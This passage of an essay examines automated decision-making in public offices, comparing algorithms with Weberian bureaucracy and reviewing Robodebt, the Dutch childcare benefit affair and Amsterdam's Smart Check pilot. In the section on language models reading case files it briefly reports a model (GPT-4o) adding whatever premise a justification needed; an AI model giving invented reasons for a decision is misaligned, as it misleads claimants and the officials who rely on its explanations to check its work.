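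The logic is more helpful with unfairness that arises before the decision. In one of Belle's examples, a company gives a high salary to any eligible employee the manager promotes. The man is eligible and the woman isn't. Promoting the man is counterfactually fair, meaning that the result would be the same if his gender were different, because only eligibility matters. Promoting the woman doesn't get her a high salary, and it still wouldn't if she were an ineligible man. Someone who examined only the promotions would therefore find that gender has no effect on them, even though no woman at the company can get a high salary.

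Belle therefore adds a condition that at least one man and one woman must be eligible. If the condition isn't met, the agent has to set aside the existing facts about eligibility and include steps in its plan that make people eligible. A plan passes if it first makes both employees eligible and then promotes them both. In Broward County, the corresponding earlier steps would be those that lead to a long arrest record, such as where police patrol and whom they stop, and no threshold at a bail hearing can change those.

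## How far an algorithm resembles a bureaucracy

The standard account of how public offices decide cases by written rule comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Economy and Society* appeared shortly after his death in 1920. Weber described an ideal type, a simplified model to compare real offices with. In it, officials apply general written rules and keep files on their cases. Each official may decide only a defined range of matters and answers to a superior. Officials get their posts through training, earn a salary and don't own the office or anything in it. They decide "without regard to the person", so it makes no difference whether they like an applicant or know her father.

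Weber compared bureaucracy to a machine. He thought modern businesses needed to predict what the state would do, and general rules made that possible. The same rules protect people with no friends in the office, because officials may not hand out exceptions as favours. Peeters and Schuilenburg (2018) point out in *Machine justice* that the aim was predictable outcomes more than efficiency in today's sense.

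Officials in the Dutch student grants department once looked at the whole person, which Weber's rule forbids. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) report in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that the education ministry treated a grant more as a favour than as a right. Officials guessed the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and rang students to ask how they were getting on. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

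### Weber's features in a program

A rule-based program has most of the features on Weber's list:

| Feature | In an office | In a program |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | An official reads the rule and applies it | The computer runs the rule as code |
| Files | Forms, letters and notes, including remarks nobody asked for | Database fields that a designer chose |
| Fixed competence | An official may decide only certain matters | The program accepts only certain inputs and gives only certain outputs |
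| Hierarchy | A superior signs the decision and can overrule it | The program's owner can change the code for all cases at once |
| No regard to the person | The official must ignore what he sees | Nothing outside the fields can affect the result |
| Discipline | A superior can promote or dismiss the official | Nobody can reward or punish the program |

On rules and impersonality, the program fits the ideal better than any official could; for example, it can't see the car. The match is weaker for files. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, observe that nothing guarantees that digital systems produce the records an inspector would need, or that anyone stores them safely. The last row, which matters most when something goes wrong, doesn't match at all.

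### Where discretion goes

Real offices have never worked quite as Weber's model describes, because written rules leave gaps. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out. They have discretion, the freedom to depart from the written rule in a particular case. Police officers who tolerate drivers slightly over the speed limit, for example, in effect raise it. Zacka (2018), a political theorist who did eight months of fieldwork in an American anti-poverty agency, also found the work less rule-governed than it looks from outside. Front-line staff have to make choices because the directives they receive are often vague or conflicting.

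Bovens and Zouridis describe how computers shifted officials' discretion to other people. The Dutch grants department began to mechanise in the mid-1960s. At first its computers only stored information and printed officials' decisions. As the computers took over more steps and the number of applicants grew, the department had to spell out parts of the assessment that it had previously left to officials' judgement. It became what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials fill in fixed templates and follow decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program makes nearly all the decisions, and its designers have the most discretion.

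This makes some abuses harder. To give girls smaller grants, a designer would have to write the deduction into the code, where a colleague or a court could find it. But a designer who decides how to count a family's income decides it for every student in the country. The Netherlands had built its safeguards around officials and single decisions: a superior's signature, a legal check, a right to object and a cheap appeal to a court. The students' files don't record the designer's choice, even though it affects all of them.

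Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, think that people far less powerful than designers can also end up with discretion. They start from *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), in which the French sociologist Michel Crozier describes a state-owned industrial monopoly. Strict rules covered almost everything in its factories except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they could largely choose how and when to do it, which gave them power that no organisation chart showed. Pääkkönen and colleagues conclude that people gain discretion wherever it remains uncertain how an algorithm works or what to do with its results.

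In Los Angeles, a program ranked homeless people for housing by calculating each person's score from a survey, then matched high scorers with vacant homes. The scoring left no room for judgement, but the people who recorded the answers disagreed about how to record them. They sometimes judged the same applicant differently because of the applicant's attitude. In American courts, risk scores are only advisory, so judges keep their discretion and can ignore or criticise a score.

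The two accounts are compatible. The designer decides what follows from a "yes", but the person giving the survey still decides whether an applicant's answer counts as one. Automating the rule makes that judgment more important, because no official looks at the applicant afterwards. Automation can also create work. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a two-year study of a child welfare agency, found that caseworkers collected information to feed to algorithms and did extra repair work when the systems functioned badly.

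### One claim in two offices

Suppose Denise, a cleaner, earns £600 a month and claims a benefit worth up to £900 a month. The benefit is reduced by half of any wages above £200 that month, so she normally gets £700. One summer her employer reports June's wages late, so the official record shows no wages for June and £1,200 for July.

In a paper office, Denise takes her payslips to the counter. The clerk sees that one of them is for June and awards £700 for each month. A superior signs the decision. If Denise disagrees, she knows which office made the decision and can object there before going to court. But she also depends on the clerk, who may be careless, dislike her, or notice that she came by car.

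The automated office resembles the one Raso and Adelmant describe in *Bureaucracy*, which runs Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. Denise fills in a form and proves her identity online, and books an interview with a caseworker. After that she mostly communicates through an online journal, where some messages come from staff around the country and many are automatic. The program gets her wage figures from the tax office, which gets them from her employer.

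It pays her £900 for June and £400 for July. Over the two months she loses £100, because she had no recorded wages in June to set the £200 allowance against. In July she also has £300 less than usual for the rent. Her caseworker can see from the payslip what happened, but can't correct the figure, because it is part of the tax office's data.

Denise lost £100 because her employer sent a report late, somebody had chosen to assess wages month by month, and a designer had connected the payments to the tax data, but nobody decided that she should lose the money. Raso and Adelmant explain that this makes a legal challenge difficult because a claimant usually has to name a responsible department or senior official, and a court's order has to bind someone who can carry it out. The contractors who write the software have taken no oath to serve the public, and the agency's internal reviews don't cover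 them. Officials also blamed each other when offices ran on paper, but they now have many more people and systems to blame.

Automation has an advantage here, though. The program treats everyone whose employer reports late the same way, so once somebody understands the fault, a single change can fix it for all of them. In the paper office, each clerk has to notice the problem separately.

### Cases nobody foresaw

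Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argue in *Street-Level Algorithms* that the main difference between officials and algorithms is timing. An official who meets an unfamiliar case can reconsider what the rule is for before deciding. An algorithm produces its decision first, and its designers can correct it only afterwards, if anyone complains.

Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. In 2008 mothers protested the company's action against photographs of them breastfeeding, and it changed the policy to allow such pictures. Its moderators then had to decide whether a picture counted if the baby wasn't feeding at that moment, or if the person at the breast was an adult. They debated what the exception was meant to protect and drew the line accordingly. An image classifier applies the boundary it learned from its training data without any such debate, and it can misclassify a new kind of picture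 with high confidence.

The delay harms more people when a program handles many cases. If it decides 400 claims a day and the first successful complaint takes 30 days, it has decided 12,000 claims by then. If one claim in a hundred has the unforeseen feature, 120 people have received a wrong decision. Designers can write exceptions into the rules beforehand, as defeasible logics allow, but only the exceptions they think of.

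This contrast overstates the flexibility of officials, who can reconsider a rule but often don't. *Discretionary Trees* used machine learning to study how caseworkers assigned help to homeless households when they had no formula to follow. Their decisions were still highly predictable, so a program could have copied most of them. The few it would have got wrong may be the exceptions that make discretion worth having, or they may be prejudice, and predictability alone doesn't show which.

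Pääkkönen and colleagues object that Alkhatib and Bernstein's theory covers only algorithms that replace people, a limit Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge. Most algorithms work alongside people who can notice a strange case, but noticing is not enough if those people, like Denise's caseworker, have no power to act on it.

### Impersonal decisions without a rule

A benefit formula and a trained neural network are both impersonal, but only the formula states a rule that a claimant can dispute. Denise can argue that the office has misread the £200 allowance, or that the allowance is too low. If a network gives her claim a fraud score of 0.83, she has no stated rule to challenge. In this respect, a learned model resembles Weber's bureaucracy less than the old rule-based program did.

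Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, accepts that machine-learning models seldom yield the causal reasons officials usually give, but doubts that American law requires such reasons. An inspector who fines a food company for storing meat too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. An agency could likewise describe what its model is designed to achieve and show that it performs at least as well as the existing process.

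The comparison works when there is something independent to measure. An inspector can check one thermometer against another, but an agency deciding whether someone is too disabled to work may have only its own past decisions to compare with. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of the fifteen busiest judges in one American disability benefits office, some of whom granted fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%. A model that agreed with one of these judges would disagree with another. Coglianese suggests having a panel of experts examine the cases in which the model and human officials differ. This would help, but the panel would need to give the reasons that the model lacks.

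Peeters and Schuilenburg call algorithms the digital offspring of bureaucratic procedure. They also note that the traditional office determined a person's status, such as whether she qualified for a grant, whereas police and courts increasingly use algorithms to predict what she will do. A grant applicant can prove her earnings with a payslip, but someone predicted to commit a crime next year has no document to prove that she won't.

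### Restraint or excuse

People who value procedure have good reasons. Binding rules limit what officials can do to a citizen they dislike, and they give people with the same facts the same result. Coglianese thinks automation fulfils this idea. A program that calculates a benefit can't take a bribe, and its designers have to state its objective precisely, which may push legislators to write clearer laws. The judges with grant rates of 10% and 90% show how unequal an office's decisions can be when its officials have discretion.

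Critics answer that officials can hide behind a rule. Peeters and Schuilenburg list how the virtues of an office turn into faults. Impersonality, for instance, becomes indifference. Weber himself worried about an "iron cage" in which people serve procedures and no longer ask what the procedures are for. Crozier described a vicious circle in which an office that fails because its rules are too rigid responds by enforcing them more strictly.

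Both sides can be describing the same clerk. The clerk who tells Denise that the rules don't allow a correction may also refuse a bribe from her neighbour. Whether the rule works as a restraint or an excuse depends on whether Denise can take her payslip to somebody with the authority to correct the record. If she can, the clerk's strictness does little harm, but otherwise nobody has to defend the result.

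Coglianese would give people a right to human empathy in place of a right to a human decision, since automated decisions may be more accurate than human ones. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because Denise may already have a very sympathetic caseworker and is still £300 short in July.

### Ethics sinks

Schmitz and Bryson begin from a bargain in Weber's system, in which officials give up some freedom to act on their personal convictions and in return carry little blame for decisions that comply with the rules. The blame passes up the hierarchy to elected politicians, whom voters can remove. The bargain fails if the blame stops at something that can't be held accountable.

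Schmitz and Bryson call such an arrangement an "ethics sink", a gap in responsibility that people fail to notice because they wrongly treat a machine as the responsible party. "The system rejected your claim" is a small example. Their argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. Accountability in an office works through rewards and penalties, and people have lasting reasons to avoid losing their jobs or their liberty. An operator can edit a program's objectives or delete its memory in a moment, so penalties can't reliably deter the program.

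Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI has to create ethics sinks, and blame the way people design software and offices. They propose three conditions:

1. For every decision that AI affects, a clear and just line of accountability leads to human beings.
2. The people who use a system can verify that its outputs are correct and appropriate.
3. An office introduces AI only where this doesn't damage legitimacy, which means faithfully carrying out the law, or stewardship, which means keeping the state stable and capable over the long term.

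Denise's office fails the first condition. Her caseworker has to face her anger but has no power over the payment. Schmitz and Bryson borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The office could let caseworkers override the wage record when they have seen a payslip, and name a senior official who answers for the link to the tax data.

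The second condition is harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They hold that people can always check a system's work in a public office, because laws go in and readable decisions come out. Their example is a program that highlights where two documents disagree, which a reader can check by looking at both. Checking a disability decision means reading the medical file and deciding the claim again. An official who did this every time would save no work, and one who doesn't may trust the output without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. An office can reduce the problem by fully rechecking a random sample, but this only estimates how often the system is wrong and doesn't establish whether Denise's decision was right.

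### When a language model reads the file

Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote about programs whose boundaries are set before a case arrives. A language model can read Denise's payslip, her employer's apology and the regulations, and propose moving the wages back to June before the office pays her, even if nobody has created a database field for late reports. This answers much of the objection about timing.

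Facebook's moderators could apply what they learned from one case to the next. A language model normally carries nothing over from one file to another unless the office stores the earlier decision and supplies it again. Without that record, the model could give two people in Denise's position different answers because their files were worded differently. To treat like cases alike, the office would need a collection of precedents and a superior who decides which exceptions belong in it, both of which resemble features of bureaucracy as Weber described it.

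Unlike a fraud score, a language model can also write Denise a letter with reasons. But a convincing reason may have had no influence on the decision. A model that has to justify a refused claim could add whatever premise the justification requires, as GPT-4o did in Farjami and colleagues' medical case. If the letter says that Denise lost money because her payslip was missing, staff can test that reason by adding the payslip and seeing whether the decision changes.

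Discretion would also move again, some of it to the company that trains the model and some to the official who writes its instructions. The example of Crozier's maintenance workers suggests that welfare advisers might gain too. If it is uncertain what leads the model to grant an exception, advisers who have seen hundreds of its decisions will know best how to phrase a request. Claimants without an adviser would do worse on the same facts. Clerks also respond to well-written letters, but different clerks respond to different phrases.

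That variety among officials has a value of its own, which is why Schmitz and Bryson include stewardship in their third condition. Drawing on Zacka's work, they argue that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, question bad instructions and sometimes expose them to the public. Suppose a minister orders an office to refuse every correction for late wages. Among 500 officials, some would probably protest. If one company's model did their work, the order might take effect overnight without objection. Such compliance has a democratic advantage when the order is lawful and voters chose the minister, since officials can also obstruct policies they merely dislike. Schmitz and Bryson think most offices are inefficient enough to improve in one respect without getting worse in the other. They report no test of this, and it seems least likely where a model replaces the people who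 would have objected.

An office could keep those people and have the model draft decisions for them. They might then approve whatever it drafted, especially since, as Schmitz and Bryson note, systems that communicate in natural language influence people's judgement more. Pääkkönen and colleagues suggest a precaution for judges who use risk scores, though they haven't tested it. The judge makes a prediction before seeing the program's, and if the two are far apart, each must come with a list of reasons. A benefits office could do this for one claim in twenty, chosen at random, to learn how often officials who haven't seen the model's answer reach a different one.

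## What happened when public offices automated their rules

Denise lost £100 because a program counted her wages in the wrong month. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government made a similar mistake on a national scale through a program known as Robodebt. The government assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly across the year, and told more than 400,000 of them to repay benefits.

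### Robodebt

In Australia, the benefit someone can claim depends on what they earn each fortnight. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11, but the tax records it used gave earnings for a whole year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, the department relied heavily on "income averaging". Its program divided a person's earnings for the year by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

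Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the second half. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus half of any income above A$100 in that fortnight.

| | What happened | What the program assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, fortnights 1–13 | A$2,000 each | A$1,000 each |
| Earnings, fortnights 14–26 | Nothing | A$1,000 each |
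| Correct benefit, fortnights 14–26 | A$500 each | A$50 each |
| Benefit she received, fortnights 14–26 | A$500 each | A$500 each |
| Debt | Nothing | 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 |

The arithmetic is right, but the premise that she earned the same amount every fortnight is false. Averaging does no harm to people with steady wages, so testing the program only on them would have revealed no fault, but one test case of a student with a summer job would have exposed the error. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that the premise is especially unlikely to hold for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

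The scheme drew heavy public criticism as early as the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the inquiry. As Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected averaging in many cases, but the scheme continued. Some people paid, and others, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), faced demands from debt collectors or lost their tax refunds. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages.

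By then it had claimed A$1.73 billion unlawfully, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, according to Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court. The government made most of the refunds in late 2020. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million, which Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest and legal costs. The applicants appealed in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which makes the average roughly A$3,800. Payments should start by the end of 2026, according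 to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The government is also changing the law so that the compensation doesn't count as income, since otherwise it could reduce the benefits of people who still claim them.

The Royal Commission called the Robodebt scheme "neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the NACC declined to investigate them in June 2024 because it expected little new evidence. The NACC later did investigate, and announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. One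 of the two, a senior manager, had intentionally misled officials in another department while a 2015 Cabinet submission was being prepared, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

Better testing could therefore have shown managers that averaging gave wrong debts, but it couldn't have made them report this to the Cabinet.

### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

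In the Netherlands, officials and judges applied the harshest rule themselves. Childcare benefit covers part of what parents spend on childcare, and parents must pay the rest. For years, if parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax office reclaimed the entire benefit. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed a proportionate reduction.

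Suppose a family spends €12,000 on childcare, receives a benefit of €10,000, and can document only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. Under a proportionate rule, the tax office would reclaim about €400. In such cases it reclaimed all €10,000, often years later, after the family had spent the money.

From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk model to select applications for checking. In July 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the office had broken privacy law and that some of its risk indicators, including nationality, were discriminatory. Tax office staff also selected families without the model. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the office had stopped the benefits of 232 families because it suspected fraud at their childminding agency.

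A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned in January 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The debts drove families into poverty, and some children ended up in foster care. The government offered each affected parent at least €30,000.

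An invented example separates the two causes. In each of two groups, 100 families have the paperwork gap described above. The office checks 60 of these families in group A and 20 in group B, and finds the gap in each family it checks:

| | Reclaimed from group A | Reclaimed from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Biased selection, all-or-nothing rule | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| Equal selection, all-or-nothing rule | €400,000 | €400,000 |
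| Biased selection, proportionate rule | €24,000 | €8,000 |
| Equal selection, proportionate rule | €16,000 | €16,000 |

Making the selection fair moves €200,000 of ruinous demands from one group to the other and leaves the total unchanged. Changing the recovery rule removes 96% of the harm, although families in group A are still three times as likely to face a check. The size of the debts in the real affair therefore came from the recovery rule, and part of the unequal risk of being given a debt came from the model. A fairness audit of the model alone would have missed the recovery rule, which was the larger problem.

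### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they began work on their own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a program that would send fewer people to the investigators and be right more often about those it sent.

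Amsterdam gave journalists the model and the results of tests by group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model scored each application on 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The features did not include nationality, gender or age. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labeled "investigation-worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the training data did not represent the population the model would be used on.

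Officials then had to choose a definition of fairness. For the first version of the model, four common measures gave these results:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the group that it flags wrongly | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Among people with nothing wrong, the share it flags | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Among people it flags, the share with nothing wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

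The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows a bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden and that every group should carry the same amount of it.

That reason is a good one, but the measure counts wrongful flags as a share of everyone in a group, not just the innocent people in it. The figures imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones had nothing wrong with their files. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would have met the city's definition, but an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for an innocent Dutch applicant. The estimate of who was innocent also came from caseworkers' labels, which the city admitted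 were partly subjective.

The first model failed the city's test. On applications from April 2021 to March 2022, it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Human experts rechecked the flagged files, and the applicants faced no consequences.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. Suppose the past cases include 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy. If each of the 60 investigation-worthy non-Western applicants counts as 0.83 and each of the other 40 as 1.25, the two sets carry equal weight. For the Western applicants, the 40 investigation-worthy cases count as 1.25 each and the other 60 as 0.83. The model is then less likely to treat features common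 among non-Western applicants as warning signs. The model isn't given anyone's nationality, but the developers need that information to set the weights.

On the old applications this worked, and internal tests even showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The results by group show how the bias moved:

| Group | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted, old applications | Reweighted, pilot |
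|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch wrongly flagged more | Non-Dutch wrongly flagged more | Roughly equal | Dutch wrongly flagged more |
| Gender | Women wrongly flagged more | Men 14% more likely | Men still more likely | Women 22% more likely |
| Parents | The city didn't check | Parents more likely | Gap grew | Parents more likely |

The model also flagged more people for investigation and was no better than caseworkers at finding cases that warranted it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He said later that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias".

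The pilot shows that a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on past cases and violate it on new ones. The reweighting may not be why the model found so few bad files in the pilot, since the reweighted model had outperformed caseworkers in the earlier tests. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for a population with far fewer bad files than the training data. Raising it would have reduced wrongful flags, but not necessarily the gap between groups.

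Chance may also explain some of the reversal. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the same relative gap, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for roughly another 12 months. But that meant investigating more real applicants, and the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

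Reducing bias on one definition doesn't always increase it on another, although Lighthouse Reports claims it does. The theorems about COMPAS don't imply this, and a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps together. The trade-off did appear in Amsterdam, where the gap in wrongful flags shrank after reweighting but the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially.

In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates called for an end to the experiment with a fairer model, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unequal treatment of migrant women. The city, which had hoped to save €2.4 million a year, estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

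### Where a mistake costs less

*Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) describes how the US Social Security Administration uses a program to predict which disability claims are likely to succeed and moves them to the front of the queue. A judge still decides each claim, so a wrong prediction makes someone wait longer but doesn't deny them the benefit. Another of the agency's programs checks judges' draft decisions for mistakes, such as references to regulations that don't exist. Both uses seem sensible, but Bell reports no measurements of how well they work.

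France's tax authority used image recognition on aerial photographs to find undeclared swimming pools. The program, which reportedly cost €26 million to develop, uncovered more than 20,000 pools and about €10 million in revenue in nine regions. The authority later extended it across the country. Critics claimed an error rate of 30%, partly because the program mistook solar panels for pools. An owner can refute that kind of mistake with one photograph, whereas an Australian who received a notice about 2010–11 might have needed payslips from a job they left years ago. In 2023, France's Court of Audit found too little evidence that automated detection of tax evasion was effective.

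### Technological due process

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, anticipated many of these failures in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Governments normally make general rules in public and hold a hearing when they apply a rule to an individual. Citron argued that automation can bypass both safeguards, because programmers change the rule while coding it and nobody holds a hearing about the code. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

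Citron proposed that programs record which rules they apply to each person, so that the notice can explain the decision. She also proposed that officials be required to explain why they rely on a program's answer, and that agencies let outsiders test the code. She answered the objection that these safeguards cost too much. American courts weigh the cost of a safeguard against what one person stands to lose, so paying an expert to examine the code rarely seems worthwhile. But a fault in the code affects everyone whose case the program handles. It would be absurd to spend A$100,000 on an expert to contest one debt of A$5,850, but the same fee divided among the 400,000 people in Robodebt is 25 cents each.

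Telling people the reasons for a decision is the easiest of these safeguards to provide when the program follows a written rule. If every Robodebt letter had included the sentence "We divided your yearly wages by 26", many people would have seen the mistake at once. Reasons are harder to give when the program is a learned model. Bell argues that American administrative law expects agencies to judge people by announced criteria, and that courts would probably reject a criterion with no intuitive connection to the harm, even if it predicted well.

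Public notice also has to stay accurate. Amsterdam listed Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the government's public list of algorithms, and its entry there, *Researchworthiness*, now marks it as out of use. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, but the text still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than staff do, which the pilot had contradicted two years earlier.

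According to Bell, American law generally doesn't treat the burden of being investigated as a harm, so an innocent person flagged by a program has few grounds for appeal. Amsterdam based its definition of fairness on the opposite view, that a needless investigation is itself a harm.

### Whether human review works

Governments often promise that a person will check the program's answer. In Smart Check's design, one employee confirmed that a flagged file deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

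Such training has a purpose because people often defer to programs. Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of medical decision aids in 2012 and found that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. But people may defer to human advisers just as much. In experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, Dutch participants, including 1,345 civil servants in one study, followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's.

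Some reviewers do catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call and the family's records. A Robodebt reviewer who saw only the averaged income would have had nothing to compare it with. According to Amnesty International, Dutch officials who checked applications selected by the childcare risk model were not told the reasons for the selection.

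Like Denise's caseworker, some reviewers can't change a program's decision. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, describes an Australian program that sets how much home care older people receive. The program often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who meet them aren't allowed to correct it. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of the Australian parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them, and review them on request. As the report describes it, the bill would help an older person learn why a program gave her too few hours, but she would also need an assessor who could add more.

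Proper review is expensive, but skipping it can cost more. If officials had spent three hours on each of 400,000 Robodebt cases, at A$100 an hour, to obtain the real fortnightly wages, the review would have cost A$120 million, about a fifth of the A$587 million in the two settlements. It would also have shown early on that many of the debts didn't exist.

### Appeals and the power to stop

An appeal helps only the person who brings it unless the office applies the result to everyone else. The Australian department kept using averaging even though tribunals repeatedly rejected it. Dutch parents could appeal to judges, but until 2019 the judges applied the same all-or-nothing rule as the tax office, so an appeal over whether the rule had been misapplied couldn't help those harmed by the rule itself.

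People who depend on benefits seem to know the limits of appeals. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a survey in which offering a right of appeal raised recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly. Their reluctance to trust these decisions is reasonable, since an appeal takes time and effort, and a family may have to live without the money until it succeeds.

Somebody needs the authority to suspend a rule for everyone. An office could agree in advance that after, say, 20 successful appeals on the same ground, it will stop issuing such decisions until an outside lawyer has reviewed the rule. Under Robodebt, the government claimed about A$33 million a month, so a three-month pause would have delayed roughly A$100 million in claims. It could still have collected any valid debts afterwards. The Royal Commission recommended a national body to monitor and audit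 automated decisions, but the government had not created one by June 2024.

Suspending a program that pays people would do much more harm than suspending one that collects from them, because claimants might be unable to pay their rent while officials investigated. The office would need a fallback, such as continuing last month's payments, and would have to accept that some of those payments would be wrong.

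Amsterdam had the authority to stop using Smart Check and could fall back on its caseworkers. The city's own tests had found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias in the caseworkers' process but has postponed it several times.
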